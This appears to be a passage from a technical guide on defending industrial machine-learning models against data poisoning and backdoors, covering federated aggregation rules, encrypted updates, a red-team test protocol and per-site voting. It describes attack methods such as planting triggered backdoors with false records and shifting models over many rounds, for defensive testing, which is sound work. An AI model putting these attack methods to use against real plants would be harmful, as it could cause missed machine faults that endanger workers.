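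No rule performs best in all these tests, so a plant can't choose one from a published ranking. Results also depend on the type of data. Liu and colleagues tested their factory-inspection attack on images, and it may not work as well on tables of readings. Chen and colleagues found that several backdoors worked well on images and text, but on Texas100, one of their two tabular datasets, one remained effective and three others did much worse.

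### Whether laboratory tests exaggerate the danger

Chen and colleagues repeated six known backdoor attacks under conditions they considered realistic. They used 100 clients that differed in data, computing power and connections. Each round, the server picked ten at random and combined their updates with FedAvg, without any defence. Between 1 and 10 per cent of clients were malicious, and the attackers could not rely on enlarged updates or see those of honest clients.

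Several of the attacks worked on nearly every dataset under idealised conditions, but under realistic ones their success varied between datasets and from round to round. One attack had a high success rate on a set of purchase records, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same time, so an operator would have noticed. The researchers conclude that backdoors remain a real threat, but a less uniform one than the literature suggests.

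These conditions differ sharply from those of ten plants that all join every round.

| Condition | 100 clients, ten picked each round | Ten plants, all in every round |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which a given compromised client takes part | One in ten on average | All |
| Share of clients that one compromised client represents | 1% | 10% |
| Compromised clients needed for at least four attackers in a round, with 99% certainty | 71 | 4 |

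One compromised plant in ten is at the top of the range that Chen and colleagues consider realistic. Their attackers also missed some opportunities because of slow devices and dropped connections, which would happen less at plants with fixed lines and a server on site. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that attackers can corrupt only a tiny share of clients, but that fails when a single plant is a tenth of the total. They also stressed well-guarded training software, but this would not have stopped the engine backdoor, which needed only false records and normal training.

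Other parts of the critique apply to plants as much as to phones. Any test should include the differences between honest sites, because they affect both the attack and the defence. Chen and colleagues also object to reporting only an attack's success rate in the final round. They average the rate over the last tenth of the rounds and report how much it varies, along with the effect on ordinary accuracy.

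A backdoor that works in only some rounds is less reassuring for a plant than for a phone app that is updated often, because a vendor may release the model from one round and run it for months. If the backdoor works in a third of the late rounds, the vendor has a one-in-three chance of releasing a model in which it works. The average across rounds is therefore useful for comparing defences, but the worst round that the vendor might release matters more for safety.

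### What the software offers

The comparison of 14 federated-learning platforms by Chen and colleagues also covers what each is meant for and whether it supports secure aggregation.

| Platform | Source | Use | Secure aggregation | Robust rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFF | Google | Simulation | No | None |
| FLUTE | Microsoft | Simulation | No | None |
| FATE | WeBank | Deployment | Yes | None |
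| IBM FL | IBM | Deployment | Yes | Krum |
| MindSpore FL | Huawei | Deployment | Yes | None |
| PySyft | OpenMined | Deployment | No | None |
| FedLearner | ByteDance | Deployment | No | None |
| FedScope | Alibaba | Both | No | Bulyan, Krum and others |
| PaddleFL | Baidu | Both | Yes | None |
| FedScale | University of Michigan | Simulation | Yes | None |
| FedML | University of Southern California | Both | Yes | None |
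| FedLab | UESTC, China | Simulation | No | None |
| PFLlib | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Simulation | No | None |
| Flower | Cambridge | Simulation | Yes | Bulyan, Krum |

Of the eight platforms meant for real deployments, the table lists a robust rule only for IBM's and Alibaba's. The only rules in the table are Krum, which left the engine operators with no benefit from sharing, and Bulyan, which needs at least seven plants to withstand one attacker. A small federation that wants a trimmed mean, centred clipping or trusted reference data may have to add it itself. Platforms change quickly, so a buyer should check the current documentation and ask the vendor which rule will be running.

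### A test protocol

The following protocol combines the better features of these studies. A vendor should run it before the first release and again whenever the aggregation rule, the model or the membership changes.

1. **Divide trusted records into three sets.** The plants train on the first set, the vendor chooses the stopping round with the second, and nobody uses the third until the final test. All records from one machine belong in the same set, because neighbouring records from a machine are nearly identical.
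2. **Copy the real federation.** Use the planned number of sites, with their real differences, weights and attendance. If all ten plants will join every round, they should all do so in the test.
3. **Measure the alternatives without an attacker.** Train each plant alone, then train the federation with FedAvg and with the chosen rule. If the trial records allow it, train a pooled model too.
4. **Attack from each site in turn.** The engine tests with four operators always used the same operator for attacks by one intruder. The most damaging site may be the only one with examples of a rare fault, or the one with the most weight.
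5. **Increase the number of compromised sites.** Start with one, go up to $f$, the number the rule is set to withstand, and then try $f+1$ to see how badly it fails beyond its limit.

The attacks should match the kinds of access an intruder could gain. A vendor doesn't have to write them all. Mitra and colleagues say they are releasing their code, and Chen and colleagues have published TFLlib, a test library that includes six backdoor attacks and nine attacks meant to lower accuracy.

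| Attack by the test team | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Swap or remove labels for one fault | Whether honest plants have enough examples to correct the model |
| Plant a backdoor with false records and normal training | Whether the rule stops false updates of ordinary size |
| Reverse and enlarge an update | Whether clipping and the rule work at all |
| Send a small push in the same direction every round | Whether damage builds up over a long training run |
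| Confine a backdoor to a few layers | Whether the server compares updates in enough detail |
| Send the same false update from two sites | Whether the rule mistakes agreement for honesty |
| Misreport sample counts or alarm thresholds | Whether an intruder can bypass the rule |
| Design an attack with full knowledge of the defence | Whether the other results depended on ignorance |

The last of these matters most, as the power-grid experiment showed. The people who run it should know the aggregation rule and its settings but should not have chosen them. They should have time to revise the attack after it fails.

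For each run, the team should record the error and the share of failures missed at every plant, separately for each kind of fault. An average over all plants can look good even when the aggregation rule has made the model worse at one of them. A measure that treats all errors alike is also a poor guide to safety, because overestimating an engine's remaining life is more dangerous than underestimating it. NASA's scoring formula for these engines gives a penalty of 19 points for an estimate that is 30 cycles too long, but only 9 for one that is 30 cycles too short.

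For backdoors, the team should count how many failures the model misses when the trigger is present, and subtract the number missed by a model trained without an attacker on the same triggered records. Mitra and colleagues counted every miss on triggered records as a success for the attack. In the harder engine test with Krum, the F1 score was slightly higher with the trigger (0.725) than without it (0.692), so at least some of the 16.1 per cent success rate probably comes from failures the model would have missed anyway.

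Five seeds can expose a weak defence, but they are too few to approve a strong one. A scheme that fails in 45 per cent of training runs still has a 5 per cent chance of passing five in a row. If it passes 20 in a row, the vendor can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in less than 14 per cent of runs. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent takes 59 passes in a row. This is practical for small models. At the reported 5 to 8 seconds per round, 59 runs of the engine federation would take less than seven hours for each attack.

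The vendor and the plants should agree on the pass mark before they see any results. A reasonable starting point has three conditions:

- With no attacker, every plant has a lower error than it would have by training alone.
- With up to $f$ compromised sites, no attack raises any honest plant's error above that level.
- With up to $f$ compromised sites, a trigger adds no more than five percentage points to the share of failures missed at any honest plant. This applies to every seed and to every round that the vendor might release.

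The figure of five points is a judgement, and a plant where a missed failure could kill someone should set a lower one. Mitra and colleagues treat an average success rate of 10 per cent as the practical limit. Krum met that limit in their main test, even though at least one seed was far above it. None of the shared models they tested with four operators clearly meets all three conditions. FedAvg and the trimmed mean fail on the backdoor, Krum fails on accuracy, and Krum with personalisation probably fails on accuracy too.

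If a scheme fails, the plants can add sites, obtain trusted reference data, share fewer layers, or train separately. Passing shows only how the scheme performs against the attacks they tried. They still have to check each finished model, because a real intruder will choose a trigger the test team has never seen.

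## Combine robust aggregation with encrypted updates

Operators choose federated learning to keep their process data private, but the updates they send can reveal some of it. In *DP2Guard*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) rebuilt recognisable training images from the updates clients send under FedAvg. Sensor records may be harder to rebuild, but a coordinator might still learn something about a plant's operating conditions. Many schemes therefore hide the individual updates and show the server only their total. Most robust rules can't work from a total, because a median has to sort the plants' values and Krum has to measure the distances between their updates.

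### How masks hide an update

In secure aggregation, every pair of plants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One plant adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel in the total. In the notation of Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, a plant with update $w_i$ and combined masks $r_i$ sends

$$y_i = (w_i + r_i) \bmod q ,$$

the remainder after division by a fixed number $q$. Suppose $q$ is 100 and three plants have updates of +1, +1 and −19. The mask is 37 for A and B, 52 for A and C, and 64 for B and C.

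| Plant | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +37 + 52 | 90 |
| B | +1 | −37 + 64 | 28 |
| C | −19 | −52 − 64 | 65 |

The three numbers add up to 183, which leaves a remainder of 83. The server reads remainders of 50 or more as negative, so 83 means 83 − 100 = −17, the correct total.

The 65 doesn't show that C sent the outlier. If the mask for A and C had been 72, the same three numbers would have come from an update of −19 at A and +1 at both other plants. If the mask for B and C had been 84 instead, they would have come from an outlier at B. Every mask is equally likely, so the server can't distinguish these cases. It may flag −17 as a strange total, but it can only discard the round, and an intruder who repeats the attack can stop training.

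The basic protocol also protects the privacy of updates better than the accuracy of their total. Lycklama and colleagues point out that a client using inconsistent masks can make the total take any value. A site with several gateways should combine their updates before masking, because the server can't do so once they are masked.

### Proofs that an update is within a limit

Clipping treats each update separately, so it can survive encryption. But the server can't shorten an update it can't read, and an intruder won't shorten their own. RoFL therefore makes each client prove that its update is short enough:

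1. The client sends a commitment to each number in its update. This works like a sealed envelope, which the server can't read and the client can't change later.
2. The client adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the sealed numbers respect the limit and reveals nothing else about them.
3. The server checks every proof and confirms that the masks cancel as they should.
4. The server combines the commitments and opens only the total.

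To enforce a limit on an update's length, the system also needs proof that each entry is small. Otherwise a client could pass off a long update as a short one, because the squared entries are computed modulo $q$. With $q = 100$, for example, an entry of 10 has a square of 100, which counts as 0.

The server also has to choose the limit without measuring any updates. In their tests, Lycklama and colleagues set it to 1.5 times the median length that clients reported. The server doesn't need to verify these reports, because a minority of false ones can't push the median outside the range of the honest ones.

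*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) allows more kinds of check. The check can be any published test of a single update, such as its distance from a reference update that the server computed on trusted data. A vendor with good reference data could therefore keep part of the protection of *FLTrust*. A median, a trimmed mean or Krum won't work because they compare updates with one another. Each client splits its update and proof into shares for the other clients, who verify them together under the server's supervision. The guarantee requires fewer than $\lfloor (n-1)/3 \rfloor$ malicious clients, which means at most two among ten plants, one among seven and none among four.

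The measured overhead is high compared with plain federated learning, but the measurements were made with larger models or federations than most groups of plants would have.

| Scheme and check | Numbers in the update | Computing time per client | Data per client per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lycklama and colleagues, limit on length | 262,000 | 157 s | 75 MB |
| Lycklama and colleagues, limit on each entry | 262,000 | 154 s | 51 MB |
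| The same, checking a random sample of entries | 262,000 | 9 s | 51 MB |
| Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 100 clients | 10,000 | 11 s | 132 MB |

In RoFL, the server also spends 19 to 20 seconds checking each client's full proof. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) reports under 80 seconds per client for 250,000 numbers, about half of RoFL's time, although the tests may have run on different computers.

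The time and data RoFL needs grow in proportion to the number of parameters. For the engine model of Mitra and colleagues, with 30,018 parameters, a length proof should take each plant about 18 seconds and 9 MB a round. Checking ten plants would take the server about another 22 seconds, so 50 rounds would take well under an hour. EIFFeL's requirements also depend on the number of clients, so ten plants might need only about a second and 10 MB each. This estimate is rough because the timing tests used at least 50 clients. The accuracy tests compressed the updates first, which lowered accuracy by about 7 per cent on the hardest image task.

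Checking only a sample of entries saves time but assumes that an attack pushes at least 0.5 per cent of all entries over the limit. An intruder who puts one enormous value in a single parameter would probably avoid detection. For a small model, checking every entry is practical.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues object that RoFL can detect an invalid update but can't remove it from the total, so one intruder can block every round. This matters less when the coordinator can identify each plant, since it can suspend the one whose proof failed and repeat the round. Inconsistent masks are harder to handle because the check shows that the masks don't cancel, but not whose are wrong. EIFFeL removes invalid updates and continues the round, and *Armadillo* describes a system in which the server always obtains the sum of the valid ones.

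An attacker whose update carries a valid proof can still shift the model slightly in every round. In one test by Lycklama and colleagues, a single attacker among 30 clients got around the limit by targeting an unusual way of writing the digit 7. The backdoor worked half the time after 75 rounds. They consider such persistent attacks unlikely among phones, but plants take part in every round.

### Two servers that must not collude

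To keep using an aggregation rule that compares plants' updates, each plant can split its update into two random parts and send them to different servers. Plant C could split −19 into 33 and 48, which add up to 81, equivalent to −19 in the arithmetic above. Neither part alone reveals anything about the update, but the servers can jointly calculate distances or sort values by exchanging masked results.

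The updates stay private only if the servers never pool their parts. Companies told Lycklama and colleagues that organisations had struggled to arrange this, even with an outside non-profit running one server. A consortium could ask an auditor or trade association to run one server, but if both servers were under the same cloud account, one stolen password would compromise both. An intruder in one server may also be able to let false updates through. Su, Bangalore and colleagues note in *SCIF* that when a server is malicious, four published systems of this general kind mainly guarantee privacy, not the validity of the inputs.

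One server can be enough if the plant operators accept some leakage. BREA, an earlier scheme, runs Multi-Krum on hidden updates but reveals the distance between every pair, which would show which plants operate alike. In the comparison by Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, a BREA round with 100 clients and only 1,000 numbers per update took about 12 seconds. The computation for the distances grows with the cube of the number of clients, so it should be small for ten plants.

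### DP2Guard as a detailed case

Han and colleagues designed DP2Guard for industrial devices and avoided heavy cryptography. It works as follows:

1. Each client splits its update into two parts, adds a random mask to one and subtracts it from the other, and sends them to servers S1 and S2.
2. Each server subtracts the average of the parts it received. S1 passes its results to S2, which adds the two sets together. The masks cancel, and S2 has each update minus the average update.
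3. S2 gives each client two scores. One measures how far it lies along the main direction in which the clients disagree, and the other is its median cosine with the rest.
4. S2 sorts the clients into two clusters by these scores. If the clusters are far enough apart, it excludes the smaller one.
5. S2 adjusts a trust score for each client, based 70 per cent on its past score and 30 per cent on the current round. These scores set the weights in the final average.
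6. A blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, stores the weights and the result.

The tests used 50 clients and three image sets. The table shows accuracy on the hardest set, which consists of photographs spread unevenly among the clients. The attack is the one by Fang and colleagues, which adapts to the aggregation rule. ShieldFL is a competing scheme that computes on encrypted updates.

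| Rule | 10% of clients malicious | 40% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 48.0% | 10.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 58.1% | 24.3% |
| FLTrust | 66.0% | 60.7% |
| ShieldFL | 67.0% | 59.2% |
| DP2Guard | 67.4% | 64.5% |

For one compromised plant in ten, the relevant column is the first, where DP2Guard leads ShieldFL by only 0.4 points. The results don't include the spread between runs, so this lead could be due to chance. The claims about accuracy, speed and resistance to image reconstruction rest on the designers' own tests, which included no backdoor attacks or industrial data.

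The privacy claim has a more serious problem. Han and colleagues offer a proof that neither server learns anything about an individual update, but their own formulas let S2 recover every one. Take the updates +1, +1 and −19, whose average is −5.67. After step 2, S2 holds 6.67, 6.67 and −13.33. It excludes plant C, and the published result is the average of the other two, 1. S2 knows that the same average of its own figures is 6.67, so the subtracted average must be 1 − 6.67 = −5.67. Adding that back gives +1, +1 and −19. In general, if $\hat g_i$ is what S2 holds for client $i$, $\tau_i$ are the weights, which add up to 1, and $g_{\text{agg}}$ is the published result, then

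$$g_i = \hat g_i + g_{\text{agg}} - \sum_j \tau_j\,\hat g_j .$$

DP2Guard's proof treats what server S1 sends to server S2 as random numbers, but overlooks that S2 can combine it with its own parts to recover the updates. A consortium that uses DP2Guard as published must therefore trust whoever runs S2 with all the updates.

The text excludes suspect clients, but the formula for the final average still includes them at a reduced trust score. If ten plants all began with full trust, a newly caught plant would keep about 7 per cent of the weight, enough for an update of −19 to reverse the parameter. The software has to set the caught plant's weight to zero. The clustering may also exclude an honest plant that differs from the rest. A cluster of one has no internal spread, which makes the separation test easier to pass.

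*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation for Real-Time Threat Intelligence* (Rahmati and Rahmati, 2026) proposes a scheme for critical infrastructure, with encryption meant to resist future quantum computers. Rahmati and Rahmati report that it withstands up to 40 per cent malicious clients and needs 18 per cent more computing. These figures also come from the designers' own tests, on two public network-traffic datasets.

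### Trusted hardware and small groups

Some processors have a protected area, or enclave, whose memory the computer's owner can't read. The server can decrypt the updates there, apply any robust rule and release only the result. Before sending an update, each plant checks a signed statement from the chip that identifies the program inside the enclave. The plants must trust the chip's maker and someone who has inspected the program. Enclaves have had flaws that leaked their contents. Even a correct enclave still lets through any false update that the robust rule doesn't reject.

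Another option is to use secure aggregation within small groups and apply a robust rule to the group averages. If ten plants form five pairs, a compromised plant's −19 and an honest plant's +1 average to −9. The other four pairs average 1, so the median is 1. As with bucketing, one compromised plant corrupts its whole group's average, so larger groups give more privacy but less protection against poisoning.

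| Groups of ten plants | Compromised plants the median can withstand |
|---|---|
| Five pairs | 2 |
| Two groups of three and one of four | 1 |
| Two groups of five | 0 |

Regrouping the plants each round helps the server find a persistent attacker, because every pair that includes that plant has a bad average. It also weakens privacy. If updates change little between rounds, the server can use the totals for A and B, B and C, and A and C to work out each plant's update. Momentum makes this easier because it keeps each plant's updates similar from round to round.

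### What added noise does

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one participant by adding random noise during training. A training method $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private for sites if

$$P[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]$$

for any data $D$ and $D'$ that differ only at one site, and any set $S$ of possible models. A small $\varepsilon$ also limits poisoning. Let $S$ be the models that miss a certain fault, and suppose honest training produces one 1 per cent of the time. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, one compromised site can raise this to at most 1.6 per cent. With $\varepsilon = 5$, the formula gives 148 per cent, which is no limit at all.

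The bound holds only if the guarantee covers everything a site contributes during training. Many systems protect only single records, and an intruder can falsify thousands of them. A small $\varepsilon$ for whole sites requires noise that is large compared with one site's influence. In a federation of ten, each site supplies a tenth of the average, so this noise would also obscure much of what the honest plants contribute.

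Weaker noise does little against an intruder who pushes the model in the same direction every round. In the earlier clipping example, an intruder could move an unconstrained parameter by 0.15 a round, which noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 would hide in any single round. After 50 rounds, the push adds up to 7.5, but the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of only about 1.1 because it partly cancels out. Lycklama and colleagues expect noise to help against backdoors on rare inputs, because it limits what a model memorises, but they did not test this. The noise that helped in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments also greatly reduced accuracy.

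Plants could add the noise themselves instead of encrypting their updates, but a compromised plant can leave it out. The honest plants would also have to add a lot of noise. If each of ten plants adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.5, the noise left in the average has a standard deviation of 0.47, nearly half the size of the honest updates in the example. With 10,000 phones, it would be 0.015.

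### The choice for ten plants

A consortium can trust a coordinator with the updates, pay for cryptography that supports stronger checks, or encrypt the updates and accept clipping alone.

Letting a trusted coordinator see each plant's unencrypted update gives the best protection against poisoning. The coordinator can use any aggregation rule, compare updates layer by layer, look for duplicated identities and investigate a suspicious plant afterwards. However, the coordinator, or an intruder in its server, may learn something about each plant's data. If the ten plants belong to one company, or already send their readings to the vendor that runs the server, encryption would hide little from the coordinator. Competing companies could appoint an independent coordinator and limit by contract how long it keeps the updates.

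If the members can't agree on anyone to trust, they can use cryptography. If they have good reference data, a per-update check like EIFFeL's suits them best, and it covers up to two compromised plants in ten. Without such data, they could run Multi-Krum and accept that it reveals the distances between updates. For a small model, computing time matters less than the work of turning research prototypes into audited software. IBM FL and Flower list both secure aggregation and robust rules, but a buyer should ask whether the two work together.

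Of the defenses that keep updates encrypted, clipping alone adds the least overhead, and it stops an intruder from replacing the model in one round. Each site must still prove that its encrypted update is within the size limit. Clipping alone is a weak choice for ten plants because an intruder can still shift the model with small changes over many rounds. It suits a consortium that faces serious harm from leaked process data but little from a missed fault, for example because every alarm and set point is checked independently.

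## Protect a model trained on pooled records

A vendor that copies every plant's records into one cloud can check those records, which a federated server never receives. It can also leave some out, retrain the model, and compare the results. It can't use defenses that clip or trim updates, because the plants send records instead.

### Keep each record's site of origin

All the later safeguards require the vendor to know which site supplied each record. An anonymous site code is enough if the vendor keeps the key. The key belongs in a separate system because, according to CISA, intruders can use centralised plant data to plan a more targeted attack.

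Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, proved that a vendor can't make training robust if it merges all the sites' records and ignores their origin. If a share $\alpha$ of the sites is corrupted, there are cases in which the trained classifier's error rate exceeds

$$\frac{\alpha}{8(1-\alpha)}$$

with a probability of more than one in 20, although a perfect classifier exists. For one corrupted site in ten, that is an error rate of 1.4 per cent, and collecting more records doesn't reduce it.

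Keeping the sites separate removes this limit. Konstantinov and colleagues compare each pair of sites by their discrepancy:

$$d(S_i,S_j)=\max_h\,\big|R_i(h)-R_j(h)\big| ,$$

where $h$ can be any model of the chosen type and $R_i(h)$ is its average error on site $i$'s records. The discrepancy is large if some model does well at one site and badly at the other. The vendor keeps each site that is close to at least half of the others and trains on the records of those it keeps. If fewer than half the sites are corrupted, every site it keeps is close to an honest one, so any false records among them can do little harm.

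With $k$ honest sites and $m$ records from each, the extra error is on the order of $1/\sqrt{km}+\alpha/\sqrt{m}$. If one site in ten is corrupted, this comes to $0.43/\sqrt{m}$, compared with $1/\sqrt{m}$ for a site that trains alone. So honest sites still gain from pooling, but only under the theorem's assumption that their records all come from the same distribution. Real plants differ, and this filter would discard an unusual honest plant, as a robust aggregation rule does. It is better to investigate a plant with a large discrepancy than to discard it automatically.

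If the vendor has trusted reference data, it can compare each site with that instead. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, choose the sites' weights $\alpha_i$, which add up to 1, by minimising

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,d(S_i,S_T)+\lambda\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\alpha_i^2}{m_i}} ,$$

where $S_T$ is the reference set and $m_i$ is the number of records from site $i$. The first term favours sites that resemble the reference data, and the second favours using many sites. A large $\lambda$ weights sites by their number of records, while a very small one gives all the weight to the site closest to the reference. The method doesn't require an honest majority, but the reference set has to represent every type of plant.

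Site codes also let the vendor use robust aggregation inside its own cloud. At each training step, it can compute one update from each site's records and combine the updates with a trimmed mean. The losses for unusual plants are the same as in a federation, but an intruder at a site can only falsify data, because the vendor computes the updates.

### Limit what one site can contribute

The vendor should first check readings against the limits of the instrument and the machine. It can then cap each site's weight in training. A cap alone is not enough because, as in the soft-sensor example, a site whose readings vary widely can strongly influence the model without supplying extra records.

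Range checks miss false readings that look normal. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, tested this on artificial signals that ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. Their more effective method could teach a detector to accept a shift of 0.9 if the false values stayed within the normal range, but at most 0.4 if they went beyond it. Part of the difference comes from the design of the detector's output, which limited shifts beyond the range to 0.5.

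Checks on how readings relate to one another are more useful. A tank level can be within range but still impossible, for instance if it falls while more water flows in than out. The vendor can apply such checks to the whole archive, including records that predate the checks.

Each site should have its own alarm threshold and normalisation constants, calculated from its own data during healthy operation. When the vendor needs a shared value, such as a starting threshold for a new plant, it should use the median across sites. In the earlier example, where one false report raised the mean threshold from 2 to 11, the median stays at 2.

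### Train without each site in turn

To measure each site's influence, the vendor can train one model on all the records, then one more for each site, leaving out that site's records. For ten sites, that means eleven models. The vendor then compares the models' errors on trusted records, separately for each plant and each fault. Repeating the training a few times with different random seeds shows how much the results vary by chance.

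In the soft-sensor example, one corrupted site in ten reduced the pooled slope from 1 to 0. Leaving out one site at a time exposes the corrupted one, because the slope returns to 1 without it but changes only to −0.06 without an honest site.

A site can also stand out for legitimate reasons. If it has the only recordings of a gearbox fault, a model trained without it will miss that fault, whereas removing a site that supplied harmful records improves the model at the other plants. An uncompromised plant with a different feed can still look like a corrupted one on this test, so the vendor should inspect the plant's records before excluding it.

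When two sites are corrupted, leaving out one site at a time can fail to reveal either. The earlier alarm threshold was set at the 99.5th percentile of the errors from ten sites with 10,000 windows each. Suppose intruders at two of those sites each supply 600 windows with very large errors. If the vendor leaves out one of the corrupted sites, 90,000 windows remain, of which 450 lie above the threshold. The other intruder's 600 false windows are enough to account for all 450, so the threshold stays high whichever single site the vendor removes. To find the cause, the vendor has to leave out two sites at a time, which takes 45 more training runs.

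A backdoor that hardly changes the results on ordinary records, like the one in the engine experiment, can pass this test even if only one site is corrupted, because the vendor doesn't have the trigger to test the models with.

The leave-one-out models can still help if the vendor keeps them running after release. If only one site is corrupted, one of the ten models was trained without that site's records. When the trigger appears during a real fault, that model should report the fault, while the other nine may not. A majority vote would discard the warning, so an engineer should inspect the machine if any of the ten reports a fault. This rule will cause more false alarms, and the vendor should use trusted records to measure how many before adopting it.

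### Let one model per site vote

Training a separate model on each site's records gives a stronger guarantee. At each plant, the vendor runs all the site models on the same readings and reports the answer with the most votes. A compromised site can then corrupt only one vote.

Suppose ten site models vote 7 to 3 that a machine has a fault. An intruder who controls one of the seven can switch its vote, which makes the result 6 to 4. In general, let the winning answer have $a$ votes and the runner-up $b$. In the worst case, each of $f$ corrupted sites moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, so the result is safe if

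$$a-f>b+f, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad f<\frac{a-b}{2} .$$

| Vote among ten site models | Corrupted sites that cannot change the result |
|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 4 |
| 9 to 1 | 3 |
| 8 to 2 | 2 |
| 7 to 3 | 1 |
| 6 to 4 | 0 |

The formula also applies to a count that may already include false votes. An operator who receives a 7 to 3 result knows that one corrupted site can't have decided it. If the vendor breaks ties in favour of reporting a fault, two corrupted sites can't have decided a 7 to 3 vote for a fault either.

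The method comes from *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), which divides the training records among many models by a fixed calculation on each record's contents, so adding or removing one record affects only one model. The guarantee holds only up to a limited number of false records, and an intruder with thousands of them could affect every model. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *FLCert* that a single corrupted client breaks guarantees of this kind, and they divide the clients into groups instead. Dividing pooled records by site has the same effect.

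Each model's training must also be independent of the other sites. Levine and Feizi fix the random seeds and the order of the records, and calculate normalisation constants separately for each subset. If all the models used constants from the full dataset, one site's false readings could affect every vote.

This guarantee covers backdoors, unlike those for robust aggregation, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains. It applies to each set of readings separately, including readings that contain a trigger. It does not cover a trigger that would also mislead models trained on honest records.

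#### The price of separate models

Each site model loses the benefit of pooled data. Levine and Feizi measured this loss on 50,000 photographs in ten classes. With 50 models, each trained on about 1,000 photographs, a typical model was right 56.4 per cent of the time and the models' vote was right 70.2 per cent of the time. For half of the test photographs, the vote was correct and would provably stay correct if up to nine training images were added or removed. With 250 models, the vote's accuracy fell to 55.7 per cent and the guarantee for half of the test photographs fell from nine images to five, because weaker models disagree more and leave smaller margins.

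Plants may lose more than this, because their records differ in ways that random subsets of photographs do not. Also, if only three of ten sites have ever recorded a rare fault, the models from the other seven can't recognise it and will probably outvote the three that can.

The vendor can reduce this problem by letting a site's model vote on a fault only if the site has verified examples of that fault. If three sites qualify and none is corrupted, their models would detect the fault by 3 votes to 0. If one site were corrupted, the vote would still be at least 2 to 1.

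Training each model on a group of sites recovers some of the benefit of pooling. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) describes a vote among models, each trained on a subset of the clients. With ten sites, the vendor can train a model for every group of a given size. If each group has $s$ of the $n$ sites, one corrupted site can change at most a share $s/n$ of the votes. A result is safe if the winner's share of the votes exceeds $1/2+s/n$.

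| Sites per group | Models to train | Votes one site can change | Winning share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | More than 60% |
| 2 | 45 | 20% | More than 70% |
| 3 | 120 | 30% | More than 80% |
| 4 | 210 | 40% | More than 90% |
| 5 | 252 | 50% | No guarantee |

Training each model on a pair of plants looks like a reasonable compromise for ten plants, since each model learns from twice as much data as it would from one plant, and one corrupted site still can't overturn a clear majority. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) similarly reuses each record in several models to improve the guarantee.

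The protection reduces accuracy much less if an intruder can change only labels. In that case, Levine and Feizi let each model learn from all the photographs but use the labels from only one subset. With 50 models, the vote's accuracy rose from 70.2 to 90.9 per cent. A vendor that measures vibration with its own sensors but takes fault labels from each plant's maintenance system could use this version. The shared part of the model learns from every site's readings, so the guarantee fails if an intruder can falsify those too.

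For a numerical quantity such as remaining life, the vendor can take the median of the site models' estimates. If fewer than half the sites are corrupted, the median stays within the range of estimates from uncorrupted sites. Voting is less suitable for anomaly detectors, because a detector trained only at plant A may flag plant B's normal operation as abnormal. An anomaly detector's resistance to false records therefore depends more on its type.

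### How detectors respond to contaminated records

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, compared 11 anomaly detectors on data from SWaT, a small water-treatment plant built for security research. They used 449,919 records of 44 signals, of which 12 per cent came from periods when the plant was under attack. The detectors were meant to learn from normal records only, but the researchers contaminated the training data in three ways:

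- They added randomly chosen attack records as if they were normal.
- They added the attack records closest to the average normal record.
- They added slight random noise to some of the normal records.

The number of false or altered records ranged from 1 to 10 per cent of the clean training set. The table gives F1 scores averaged over three seeds. The last column is the clean score minus the largest loss under any contamination.

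| Detector | What it treats as abnormal | Clean F1 | Worst F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | A sequence it rebuilds badly | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| LOF | A record in a sparser region than its neighbours | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| ABOD | Unusual angles to nearby records | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | A record it rebuilds badly | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| KNN | A record far from its nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.20 |
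| One-class SVM | A record outside a learned boundary | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| PCA | A departure from the main linear patterns | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| HBOS | Rare values of individual signals | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| CBLOF | A record far from the main clusters | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | A record that random splits isolate quickly | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MCD | A record far from a robustly estimated centre | 0.73 | 0.60 |

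Four of the five detectors with the best clean scores failed badly with only 1 per cent of randomly chosen attack records. KNN fell from 0.85 to 0.34, ABOD from 0.87 to 0.31, LOF from 0.88 to 0.40, and the LSTM autoencoder from 0.88 to 0.44. At their worst, KNN, ABOD and LOF were useless, because a detector that raised an alarm on every record would score about 0.22.

The stable detectors are not clearly better in normal use. Even when trained on clean data, the isolation forest missed 42 per cent of attack records and PCA missed 31 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the LSTM autoencoder. Ozbek and colleagues favour PCA and the one-class SVM as a compromise between accuracy, stability and the resources needed for training.

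The size of the collapse partly reflects how they divided the data. For all the detectors except the LSTM autoencoder, they assigned individual records to training and testing at random. SWaT records its signals every second, so many of the attack records they added to training came from the same attacks as the test records, often less than a minute apart. A detector that looks for close neighbours of a test record would find one among those added records. This is a fair test of an intruder who teaches the detector the same manipulation they plan to use, but it is weaker evidence about other attacks.

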